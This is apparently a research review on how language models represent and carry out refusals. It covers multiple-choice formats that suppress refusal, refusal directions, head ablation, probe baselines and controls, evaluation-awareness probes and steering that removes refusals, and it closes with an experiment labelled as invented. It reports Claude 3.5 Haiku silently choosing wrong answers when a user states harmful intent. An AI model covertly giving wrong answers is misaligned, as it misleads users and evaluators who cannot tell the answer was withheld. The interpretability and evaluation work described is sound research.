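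When questions came with answer options, the lens's probability for "I" stayed near zero at every layer, and Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal doesn't form. But they trained one lens on open questions and another on multiple-choice questions, which makes this result almost inevitable. At an early layer whose activations don't yet contain information about the answer, a lens can do no better than predict the average output for the question format it was trained on. For multiple-choice questions, that is about 25% for each letter and almost nothing for "I". For open questions, "I" gets its usual share of first tokens, which was about 12% in Llama. The two lenses would therefore give different probabilities for "I" even if they received identical activations. A single lens trained on both formats would be a fairer test.

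The rise of the correct letter is more reliable evidence, because a lens can't learn from average outputs which letter is right for a particular question. The widening gap between refused and answered open questions is also informative, since the same lens was used for both groups.

On open questions, however, refusal is already building at layer 11, four layers before the letter starts to emerge on multiple-choice questions. These layers don't fit the simple explanation that the letter appears before refusal can begin. If the letter-only format prevents refusal from starting to build, something must act earlier than the point where the letter emerges at the end of the prompt.

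One possibility is that the model chooses an option at an earlier token. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B and a smaller Llama model to identify the winning option. Right after the last option, the probes could identify the winning option's position in the list. When the researchers shuffled the letters without moving the options, the probes at that point could still identify the position but not the letter. They could identify the letter only near the start of the answer.

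So the model may already have chosen an option and be looking up its label in the layers where the letter emerges. But replacing the information the probes used had a negligible effect right after the options and a large effect just before the answer, so the signal right after the options may be only a by-product. That signal also appeared in intermediate layers, which may be too late to explain a difference at layer 11.

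### How close the activations come to refusal

The second internal test uses a refusal direction instead of a lens. Epifantsev and colleagues built this direction from a separate set of refused and answered prompts, then measured its cosine similarity with the activations for each question. The table gives the results for Llama at layer 11.

| Prompts | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction |
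|---|---|
| Harmless reference prompts | 0.03 |
| Usually refused questions, multiple-choice form | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions, open form | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |

The paper's threefold difference is correct for the cosines but makes the gap sound larger than it is. The activations are about 83° from the refusal direction in open form and 88° in multiple-choice form. Even in open form, the activations are only about a quarter of the way from the harmless reference to the harmful one.

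Some of the gap could come from the layout of the prompt. A different system prompt and a list of options might shift every activation away from the refusal direction, including those for harmless questions. But a constant shift would have preserved the ordering found in open form, where the cosine was lowest for questions that Llama never refused and highest for those it usually refused. In multiple-choice form, this ordering disappeared, which is the best evidence that the format weakens the refusal signal itself and doesn't just prevent the model from expressing it.

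The researchers took these activations at the marker that closes the user's message, a few tokens before the position they examined with the lens. The cosines and the letter probabilities therefore come from different positions in the prompt. The cosine gap at layer 11 also comes before the steep rise in the letter's probability, so the rise can't have caused the gap.

### Removing the heads that favour letters

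If choosing a letter suppresses refusal, disabling the components that produce the letter might bring refusal back. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) had already looked for these components in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They swapped the last token's activations between two versions of a question that listed the options in different orders. The swap began to change the chosen letter at one to three middle layers, mainly because of attention, and later layers raised that letter's score. In the Olmo model they examined most closely, only one to four of the 32 attention heads in a layer contributed noticeably to the letters' scores, while the MLP blocks raised all four scores about equally.

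Epifantsev and colleagues ranked Llama's heads by how much each added directly to the combined scores of A, B, C and D. They then ablated up to ten of the top heads on other questions, which Llama usually refused when asked without answer options but answered correctly with them. Ablating ten heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 77% to 64 or 65% and raised the probability of "I" from under 1% to about 5%. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed little.

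The paper calls this direct evidence that selecting an answer competes with refusal. But the correct letter was still far more likely than "I", so a model that always picks its most likely token would usually have answered as before. Without the letter-only instruction, "I" had a probability of about 50%, and ablation restored at most a tenth of that.

Competition for probability at the output layer could explain all of the increase. Because probabilities add up to one, lowering the letters' scores raises the probability of every other token. Suppose the four letters together start with 97% of the probability, the correct one has 77% and "I" has 0.75%. If ablation lowers each letter's score by 2.1 and changes nothing else, the correct letter falls to about 63% and "I" rises to about 5%. Both figures are very close to the measured values, and the calculation doesn't assume that any refusal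 process restarts. The researchers chose the heads because they raise the scores of all four letters, so we would expect ablating them to lower all four.

The heads' location, in about layers 24 to 31, fits this explanation. The letter emerges well before those layers, so the heads probably strengthen an existing choice. They also can't have caused the gap in cosine similarity at layer 11, because later layers don't feed back into earlier ones at the same position.

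It is also unclear which prompt produced the positive result. According to the paper's limitations section, ablation does not bring back "I" when the system prompt forces the model to give a letter, but the appendix lists such a prompt as the standard one for multiple-choice questions. If ablation fails under the instruction that stops refusals, these heads can't explain how the instruction works.

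### What held up in Qwen

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers where the correct letter emerges | 15–18 of 32 | 22–25 of 36 |
| Layers where refusal builds up on open questions | 11–25 | 16–35 |
| Similarity to the refusal direction | Clearly lower with options | Near zero in both formats |
| Probability of "I" after head ablation | Rises to about 5% | Stays near zero |
| Letter-only instruction | Produces a letter and suppresses "I" | Produces a letter |

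The general pattern from the tuned lens and the effect of the instruction both replicated in Qwen, which committed to a letter only with the instruction. The results of the two tests meant to connect letters with the refusal mechanism did not replicate. The cosines pointed weakly in the expected direction but were very noisy, and ablating the heads didn't dislodge the letter much or bring back refusal.

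Qwen refused so few questions that the cosine test covered only 67, of which Qwen had answered 40 correctly in multiple-choice form. Its refusal proxy is also less reliable than Llama's. The researchers counted both "I" and "As" as refusal openers for Qwen, but about 40% of its open replies that began with either word were not refusals. The failure to replicate is therefore not strong evidence that Qwen works differently, but it leaves only one model with evidence for the mechanism.

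### When harmful intent changes the letter

Llama's accuracy gave no sign that it was withholding answers, but a model can withhold them while keeping to the required format. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *Circuits Updates*) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a statement before the question said that the user intended to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

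A search for refusal phrases would miss this because the reply is still a letter. But the user no longer reliably gets the right answer and can't tell that anything is wrong. With two options, guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model wasn't consistently choosing the wrong answer either, since that would have brought accuracy close to zero.

To explain the errors, the researchers built on a method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head decides how much to read from each earlier position by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from the earlier one. If features with strengths $a_i$ and directions $u_i$ describe the current position, and features with strengths $b_j$ and directions $v_j$ describe the earlier one, the score before softmax is

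$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{bias and error terms},$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. Each pair of features therefore raises or lowers attention by a definite amount. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend to the right option because a "correct answer" feature there matches a query feature for needing a multiple-choice answer. Moving the "correct answer" feature to another option changed the model's choice.

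Goel and colleagues first checked whether the harmful statement changed which option the model represented as correct. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option. But the heads no longer reliably attended to that option, so the error didn't come from a later step reversing a correct selection.

The cause seems to be a refusal feature that is normally active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. This feature, on the query side, lowers the attention score by interacting with key-side features that respond to harmful phrases. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature itself.

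This can change the answer, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a head gives the right option a score of 3 and the wrong one 0.5. If we ignore all other tokens, the right option receives 92% of the attention. Then suppose the harmful statement makes the right option look dangerous, and the interaction with the refusal feature subtracts 3 from its score. The scores are now 0 and 0.5, and the right option receives only 38%. Halving the strength of the refusal feature would halve the penalty and raise the right option's share to 73%.

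Steering against the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Applying the change only to the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which supports the proposed route through attention. General damage to the model is a less likely explanation here than for many steering results, because damage is unlikely to make a model answer nearly all questions correctly.

Interventions on the harm features had less clear results. Weakening the harm-detection feature on the correct option didn't consistently restore the right answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that harm detection may be spread over many features and layers, so that suppressing one isn't enough. Some of the interactions also involve parts of the activations that the researchers' features don't describe. They present the work as preliminary, and it covers a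 single model.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* disputes how general "correct answer" features are. A model can't mark an option as correct if the question comes after the options, because attention only covers earlier tokens. Some Llama models still answered such prompts with at least 90% accuracy, using nearly the same heads as when the question came first. These features therefore can't be the only way models answer multiple-choice questions. The objection doesn't affect the Haiku experiment much, since the steering result doesn't depend on a "correct answer" feature and the same heads could use more than one kind of information.

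The base version of the model still answered every question correctly after the harmful statement. Later training must therefore have either taught the model to withhold answers or led it to apply an existing mechanism to these questions.

The results for Llama and Haiku are compatible because the prompts differed. The Haiku prompts included a statement that the user planned to hurt someone, while the WMDP questions given to Llama covered dangerous subjects without mentioning any such plan. Adding a similar statement to the WMDP questions would show whether Llama's accuracy also falls, or whether the letter-only instruction keeps refusal from affecting the answer.

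### Formats that leave room for a refusal

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested a less restrictive format than a single letter. They put example exchanges before a harmful request and began every example answer with the same words, which were a neutral label in one version and an agreeable sentence offering help in another. They then checked whether the model's own reply began the same way, and used a classifier to judge whether the reply was a refusal.

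Llama-3.1-8B copied the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals and the agreeable sentence in 51.5%. Gemma-4-31B copied the agreeable sentence in 0.1% of its refusals but in 52.1% of its compliant replies. Dai and Patel conclude that format and compliance are separate decisions in Llama, while in Gemma a decision to refuse overrides the demonstrated format.

The result for Llama is easier to interpret than Gemma's. Llama can clearly follow a format and still refuse when the format leaves space for a refusal after the required words. In Gemma, cause and effect could run the other way. Beginning with an offer of help may make the model more likely to comply, which would produce the same figures.

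This comparison helps explain the WMDP results because both involve the same Llama model. The model can follow a format and still refuse, so following a format doesn't in itself prevent refusal. The letter-only instruction is different because every reply it permits is an answer.

A strict format can also include a way to decline, and in the experiments in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), this affected refusals more than how strict the format was. The prompts required models to put factual answers inside set tags. When the instructions required an answer every time, most models rarely refused. Other prompts kept the tags but included examples in which the reply was marked as unanswered, and the share of these examples helped determine how readily models refused.

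### What a multiple-choice safety score measures

WMDP accuracy is reasonable evidence that a model can recognise hazardous information, but weak evidence of whether it would provide that information if asked directly. Llama correctly answered many questions in multiple-choice form that it usually refused in open form. A model with a high score could therefore refuse nearly every dangerous request or none.

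Low scores are ambiguous too. A model may choose the wrong letter because it lacks the knowledge, or because something in the prompt makes it withhold the answer, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost its hazardous knowledge. Asking the same questions with and without a statement of harmful intent would help distinguish the two causes.

Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice ones. They suggest that the difference in cosine similarity between the two formats might eventually serve as a summary measure, but say it isn't ready. The noisy results for Qwen are a good reason for caution, and a difference in refusal rates would be easier to interpret.

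Subtracting one score from the other can mislead, though. Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open form. The open form gave a safety score 19.6 percentage points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias. On the MMLU knowledge exam, the open score was 9.2 points lower. Multiple choice therefore doesn't consistently make a model look safer or less safe. Part of these gaps may also come from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice letters while a language model judged the open answers.

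The format can change during a test without the evaluator noticing. In one system that Gringras tested, software split each task into parts and passed them to several calls of the same model. Most of those calls did not receive the answer options, so they treated the task as an open question, and a final call turned their replies into a choice. This arrangement lowered the combined safety score on four benchmarks by 7.3 percentage points.

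## How can researchers tell a surface effect from a policy effect?

Intervening on a feature can lower a refusal count without changing any decision. The feature may control an apology that the measure looks for, or the intervention may have damaged the model. A feature that really carries the decision to refuse or comply should pass most of these tests:

| Test | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
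| Judge the complete reply | Counting a missing apology as compliance |
| Compare a probe with classifiers that see only the prompt | Crediting the model's internal state with something obvious from the question |
| Train the probe on shuffled labels | Accuracy that comes from having far more weights than prompts |
| Hold out a whole category of prompts | A probe that has learned particular topics |
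| Match prompts on layout, length and last token | A probe or direction that tracks format |
| Intervene along random and unrelated directions | Effects that any disturbance would cause |
| Try several strengths, with both signs | Damage from one large push |
| Repeat the intervention in another format and wording | An effect limited to one kind of prompt |
| Check harmless requests and other tasks | A feature that makes the model refuse, or fail, at everything |

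### Measuring refusal

| Measure | What it checks | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | Whether the reply contains a listed phrase | Missing refusals in other words, or counting a disclaimer before an answer |
| First token | How probable an opener such as "I" is | Ignoring what follows the opener |
| Trained judge | The complete reply | Errors on borderline replies |
| Human label | The complete reply | Disagreement over evasive or partial answers |

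The two quick measures can work well for one model and badly for another. Epifantsev and colleagues found that "I" was a reliable sign of refusal in Llama's open replies, but their opener test was much less reliable in Qwen's. A measure can also stop working once researchers intervene on the model. If ablating a feature makes a model refuse without saying "I'm sorry", a phrase list will wrongly record a change of policy.

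Trained judges avoid this problem but make other errors. Frank had three AI judges label 2,400 replies each from Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-mini, steered at a range of strengths, and then had people label a sample of 120. Based on that sample, the AI judges' majority vote correctly identified whether a reply was a refusal 96.8% of the time for Qwen and 88.3% of the time for Phi. The judges counted too few refusals overall, especially for Phi, so they could make an intervention look more effective than it was.

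Finer categories are harder to apply consistently. In Frank's earlier study, two AI judges agreed with a human on 88% and 90% of 96 replies when there were three categories, but on only 54% and 57% when there were eight. Most of the disagreement was over whether an answer was evasive or just incomplete.

A single label can also be misleading when a reply both refuses and answers. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* used questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying image. Further training made one small model refuse nearly all of them when the prompt told it to refuse if it lacked enough evidence. But with some training methods, about a third of its replies combined refusal wording with an attempted answer.

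### Predicting refusal from the prompt alone

If a model refuses exactly those questions that mention 2025, a probe might predict its refusals perfectly, but so would a program that searched each question for "2025". Researchers can check for this with *prompt-only baselines*, which are classifiers given the question but not the model's activations.

Kazei needed such baselines because all of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals concerned events after its knowledge cutoff, and nearly all questions about such events named a year. Among the 549 questions that Qwen refused or got wrong, always guessing "wrong answer" would be right 73.2% of the time. Kazei trained four stronger baselines. The first used the words of the question, and the second used numerical features of its text. The third added the question's subject area, and the fourth also added its expected difficulty. The table compares each probe with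 the best baseline for the same task.

| What the probe predicted | Model | Margin over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | Gemma 2 2B | +16.3 points |
| Refusal or wrong answer | Qwen3-1.7B | +7.4 points |
| Refusal or wrong answer | Llama 3.2 3B | +2.2 points |
| Event before or after the cutoff | Qwen3-1.7B | +3.0 points |
| Correct answer or not | Qwen3-1.7B | +2.4 points |

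Accuracy alone can mislead, as the fourth row shows. That probe was 98.2% accurate, but a classifier given only the text reached 95.2%. Qwen's refusal probe beat the text-only classifier by a larger margin, about four times the usual variation between test samples. The margin grew to 9.6 points on questions about events after the cutoff, where being before or after the cutoff can't separate refusals from wrong answers.

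On recent questions, the margin of Llama's refusal probe over the baselines was within the variation between samples. Llama refused almost every recent question it couldn't answer, so there was little variation in its refusals to predict. On two other question sets, its refusal probe beat the baselines by 18 to 25 points. Small margins are also slightly biased towards the probe, because Kazei compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines.

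The network computes its activations at the end of the prompt from the prompt alone, so a good enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. Even a large margin over a simple classifier therefore shows only that the network has computed something that isn't obvious from the words. This need not be a policy decision. Kazei's Qwen probe passed the test, but its direction still mainly controlled the opener.

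Predictions based on SAE features also need to be compared with a baseline. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, predicted refusals by Llama-3.2-3B from 75 features that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. On a mixture of both kinds of prompt, the predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. The predictions beat guessing by more on a set of harmful prompts with equal numbers of refusals and answers, where they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

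Some of these features mixed content with phrasing. Feature 1636 was active on requests for conspiracy stories, such as one about a faked Moon landing, and also on harmless requests to extract subject lines from company emails. The regression could give the feature only one weight, so it counted both uses as signs of compliance. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the harmless uses.

The regression itself may be another reason. It predicted the log probability of "I can't". That probability was very low even for prompts the model refused. In one test, the threshold for predicting a refusal corresponded to a probability of less than one in a trillion. The regression had no constant term and SAE features are never negative, so most of the weights would tend to be negative to match the low average log probability. A negative weight is therefore weak evidence that a feature promotes compliance.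 The tiny probabilities also suggest that "I can't" was a poor proxy for refusal in this model.

### Probes that can fit any labels

Frank trained probes on 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 controls. In Qwen3-8B, each activation vector $x_i$ contains 4,096 numbers, so a probe has 4,096 weights $w$ with which to match 48 labels $y_i$:

$$w \cdot x_i = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 48.$$

When a probe has far more weights than training prompts, some set of weights will almost always fit the labels, whatever they are. The political probes reached 100% accuracy on their training prompts, but probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did too, at every layer tested from the third onwards. Probes that separated food from technology or geography from music also reached 100%, and their labels were meaningful but unrelated to refusal. Perfect accuracy was therefore not evidence of a special mechanism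 for political content.

On prompts left out of training, the probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50% accuracy, which is chance, while the political probes scored between 73% and 100% across eight models.

Holding out a whole category also keeps a probe from scoring well just by recognising the topic. If some questions about Tiananmen Square are in the training set, for example, a probe can classify the remaining ones by their subject. Frank trained probes on five political categories and tested them on the sixth. Their average accuracy at each model's best layer was between 93.8% and 100%, but Frank chose that layer using the same test results. Averaged over a fixed range of middle and later layers, accuracy was 78.8% for GLM-4-9B and 83.3% for Phi-4-mini. Each held-out category also had at most 16 prompts, so a few errors could change its score a lot.

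Testing a probe on a held-out category doesn't rule out that it is detecting format. If every political prompt had lettered options and no control did, a probe that detected the letters would score 100% on any new topic.

### Layouts and last tokens

Something similar happened in research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. A common method is to train a probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in layout as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated layout from purpose in Llama-3.1-8B. She had an AI model rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue test as evaluation prompts in a conversational layout. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that the probes classified as evaluation.

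| Purpose | Layout | Probe trained on benchmarks and chats | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | Conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use | Conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark. Tone doesn't explain its errors, because it still classified almost all real requests as ordinary use after they were rewritten in formal academic language. Length doesn't explain them either, because Devbunova trained the probe on benchmark questions and chats of matched length.

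A difference in means can fail in the same way. Suppose that evaluation adds a vector $e$ to the average activation and a benchmark layout adds $f$. Comparing benchmark questions with chats gives $e+f$, which mixes purpose with layout. Averaging over both layouts gives

$$\tfrac12\big[(e+f)+e\big]-\tfrac12\big[f+0\big]=e,$$

so the layout cancels out, provided it adds the same vector in both contexts.

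*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that the second probe recovered a genuine signal of context. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the first probe, because the real requests all came from one collection of chats and the evaluation prompts came from others. The second probe could therefore have learned to tell the sources apart. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, although researchers had compiled those prompts for evaluation.

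A single token can have a similar effect. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, estimated a harm direction at the last token of the instruction for 75 separate training runs of small models. They then measured how much of the variation in harm scores depended only on what that last token was. If $s_i$ is how far prompt $i$ extends along the direction, $\bar s$ is the average over all prompts and $\bar s_{t(i)}$ is the average over prompts with the same last token, that share is

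$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_i(\bar s_{t(i)}-\bar s)^2}{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2}.$$

For example, suppose two prompts that end in one token have scores of 5 and 6, and two that end in a different token have scores of 1 and 2. The group averages are 5.5 and 1.5 and the overall average is 3.5, so $\eta^2 = 16/17$, or about 94%.

In 71 of the 75 runs, the last token explained 97 to 99% of the variation, probably because 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. A direction that distinguished words from punctuation would therefore have looked like a harm direction. In the other four runs, the last token explained only 3 to 5% of the variation, and it is unclear what the direction tracked.

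The harmfulness pattern that Zhao and colleagues found only at the last token of the instruction could be a similar artefact. But their direction also changed the model's answer to whether a request was harmful, which a direction representing punctuation shouldn't do. Making the two sets of instructions end the same way would settle the question more directly.

Some directions don't depend on such details. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the researchers asked models whether statements were correct and changed the final colon of the prompt to a full stop. The truth directions stayed very similar, particularly in later layers. Removing the final "Answer" cue changed them more, and they then closely resembled the directions from statements with no question.

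The opposite check keeps the meaning and changes the surface. Frank taught three models a substitution cipher within the prompt, then gave them encoded requests. The signal for sensitive content fell by 66% in Qwen3-8B, 70% in Gemma-2-2B and 88% in Phi-4-mini. The models mostly treated the text as a puzzle to decode. A signal that tracks meaning should persist when the encoding changes, but only if the model recovers the request's meaning in time. The experiment didn't establish that this happened. Results from paraphrased requests would be easier to interpret.

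### Matched prompts and other directions

Frank's earlier study also used pairs of prompts with the same structure. It matched questions about Tiananmen Square with ones about the Kent State shootings, and questions about Xinjiang with ones about the internment of Japanese Americans. If a model refuses only the question about China in each pair, the wording is unlikely to be the reason.

Such comparisons need enough pairs. With eight pairs, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than the matched topics, but with 32 pairs the difference was 9 points. The difference for Baidu's ERNIE went from −50 to +74 points.

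The similarity between two directions depends on the kind and number of prompts. In GLM-4-9B, the cosine similarity between the political and safety directions at layer 6 was 0.93 when Frank used a narrow set of political prompts and 0.16 with a broader set. A claim that two mechanisms are shared or separate should therefore hold for more than one set of prompts.

Intervention studies need control directions as well as control prompts. A random direction of the same length tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, but it is a weak control. Two random directions in a space with 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a random push barely moves the activation along any direction the model uses. A direction built from shuffled labels is a stricter control because it comes from real differences between activations. Directions for other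 properties, such as formality, are stricter still.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* uses the first two kinds of control. The researchers built a direction from questions that each model naturally refused or answered. Steering along it raised refusals by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than steering along a random or shuffled-label direction. It also caused no refusals on 704 simple requests to describe an image, so it didn't make the models refuse everything. However, the researchers used only one direction of each control type per model, which is too few to show how much control directions vary.

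Frank ablated sentiment, formality and random directions as controls, and found that none of them consistently reduced political refusals. But most of the models refused too few prompts for a fair test. DeepSeek-R1 refused only two of 48, and the largest change from a control direction was also two prompts. Qwen3-8B was a better test because it refused 17 of 72, and no control changed that total by more than two. But ablating a political direction built from all eight topics lowered Qwen's refusals by only about four prompts, from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

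A *dose curve* shows how behaviour changes as an intervention gets stronger. If refusals change steadily, and change the other way when researchers reverse its sign, the direction is a more likely cause than general damage to the model. Replies should also stay coherent. When Frank varied the steering strength in Qwen3-8B, refusals on Tiananmen questions fell steadily from 100% to zero, although there were only eight such questions.

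The ablation experiments in the earlier study reversed the component along the political direction instead of just erasing it, as Frank's test of single heads did. Most refusals remained when Frank subtracted the component twice. They disappeared when he subtracted it eight times, and the text began to lose coherence at 20. Such large reversals are weak evidence that refusal depends on the direction in normal use.

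A smooth dose curve for refusals can also hide other changes. Many of the answers that replaced Qwen's refusals were about the wrong historical event. Researchers should therefore measure whether the answers are correct, as well as how many refusals remain, at each dose.

### When layout changes the decision

A surface feature of the prompt can still affect policy. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* tested this by varying an instruction's meaning and position independently. The researchers used 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images. One of three instructions told the models to refuse if the image gave too little evidence, to refuse only unsafe requests, or to refuse anything that shouldn't be answered. Each instruction came either before or after the question. The table shows the change in refusals, in percentage points, compared with no instruction.

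| Instruction | Position | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | Before | +27.0 | +38.9 | +30.3 |
| | After | +19.4 | +30.8 | +45.2 |
| Unsafe requests | Before | +13.2 | +6.3 | −1.6 |
| | After | +10.3 | +0.2 | −2.3 |
| Should not be answered | Before | +41.4 | +30.9 | +21.6 |
| | After | +33.1 | +18.4 | +27.3 |

The safety instruction had much less effect than the other two, which makes sense because the questions were harmless. The models therefore weren't just reacting to extra text or to the word "refuse". But each instruction had only one wording, and the three differed in length and phrasing, so researchers would need to test paraphrases to fully separate the effect of meaning from that of wording.

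Moving the evidence instruction after the question, without rewording it, also changed refusal rates, which fell by about 8 points in both InternVL models and rose by 15 points in Qwen. An AI judge classified each reply as an attempted answer or a refusal, so the change was in whether the models tried to answer and not just in how their replies began.

Comparing responses to the same question reveals changes that overall refusal rates can hide. Moving the safety instruction changed Qwen's overall refusal rate by less than one percentage point, but 14.8% of the questions switched between an answer and a refusal.

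### An invented experiment with eight conditions

To separate meaning, format and style, an experiment has to vary all three independently. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a researcher writes 100 questions like the one about the locked filing cabinet, each with four lettered options. In the harmful version the user wants a colleague's papers, and in the harmless version the user has lost a key. The prompt asks for either a free-text reply or a single letter, and its wording is either plain or polite. People then read every reply and count how many decline:

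| Meaning | Required reply | Plain wording | Polite wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Free text | 80% | 76% |
| Harmful | Letter | 20% | 16% |
| Harmless | Free text | 8% | 4% |
| Harmless | Letter | 4% | 0% |

The effect of each factor is the difference between two averages of four cells:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{harmful} - \text{harmless} &= 48 - 4 = +44 \text{ points}\\
\text{letter} - \text{free text} &= 10 - 42 = -32 \text{ points}\\
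\text{polite} - \text{plain} &= 24 - 28 = -4 \text{ points}
\end{aligned}$$

These averages don't show that two of the factors *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Harmful meaning raises refusals by 72 points with free text (from 6% to 78%) but by only 16 points with a letter (from 2% to 18%), so the interaction is 16 − 72 = −56 points. Politeness lowers refusals by 4 points in every row, so it doesn't interact with the other factors.

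Researchers who compared harmful free-text requests with harmless letter requests would find a difference of 76 points and might wrongly attribute all of it to harm. A direction built from those two groups would also mix harm with format, as Devbunova's first probe mixed purpose with layout.

Suppose the researcher finds candidate features and ablates them one at a time. The next table shows what should happen if each label exactly describes what its feature does. Refusal rates are averages over plain and polite wording. For the apology column, we assume that the model apologises in 90% of its refusals to polite requests and 30% of its refusals to plain ones.

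| Feature ablated | Harmful, free text | Harmful, letter | Harmless, free text | Harmless, letter | Apologies in refusals of polite requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 18% | 6% | 2% | 90% |
| Recognition of harm | 6% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 90% |
| Policy (decision to refuse) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | No refusals left |
| Style (politeness) | 80% | 20% | 8% | 4% | 30% |
| Format (letter-only reply) | 78% | 78% | 6% | 6% | 90% |

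Ablating the policy feature removes refusals in every format, including refusals of harmless requests. Ablating the feature that recognizes harm makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, so it still refuses a few of both. Researchers could also ask the model whether each request is harmful. Ablating the recognition feature should change its answers, but ablating only the policy feature should not.

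Ablating the style feature makes the model treat polite requests like plain ones. Most of the apologies disappear, but refusals rise by only 2 points on average because politeness had little effect on them. Researchers who counted refusals by searching for apologies would wrongly conclude that refusals had fallen sharply.

The format feature is the easiest to mistake for a policy feature. Ablating it raises refusals of harmful letter requests by 60 points, and these are real refusals. But the ablation has no effect on free-text requests, and it makes the model reply to letter requests in sentences. Researchers who tested only letter requests could not tell this feature from one that directly suppresses refusal.

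Real features would probably give less tidy results, and small effects would need more data. With 100 independent replies in each cell, the 4-point effect of politeness has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so it could be chance. The interaction of −56 points has a margin of about 9, so it would be clear. The researcher should also check whether the letters are correct, because a model can withhold an answer by giving the wrong one, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when a user stated a harmful purpose.

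None of the studies discussed so far crosses harmfulness, reply format and wording in a single model. Devbunova's design comes closest. It crosses purpose with layout and varies tone separately, but it doesn't vary harmfulness or measure refusals.
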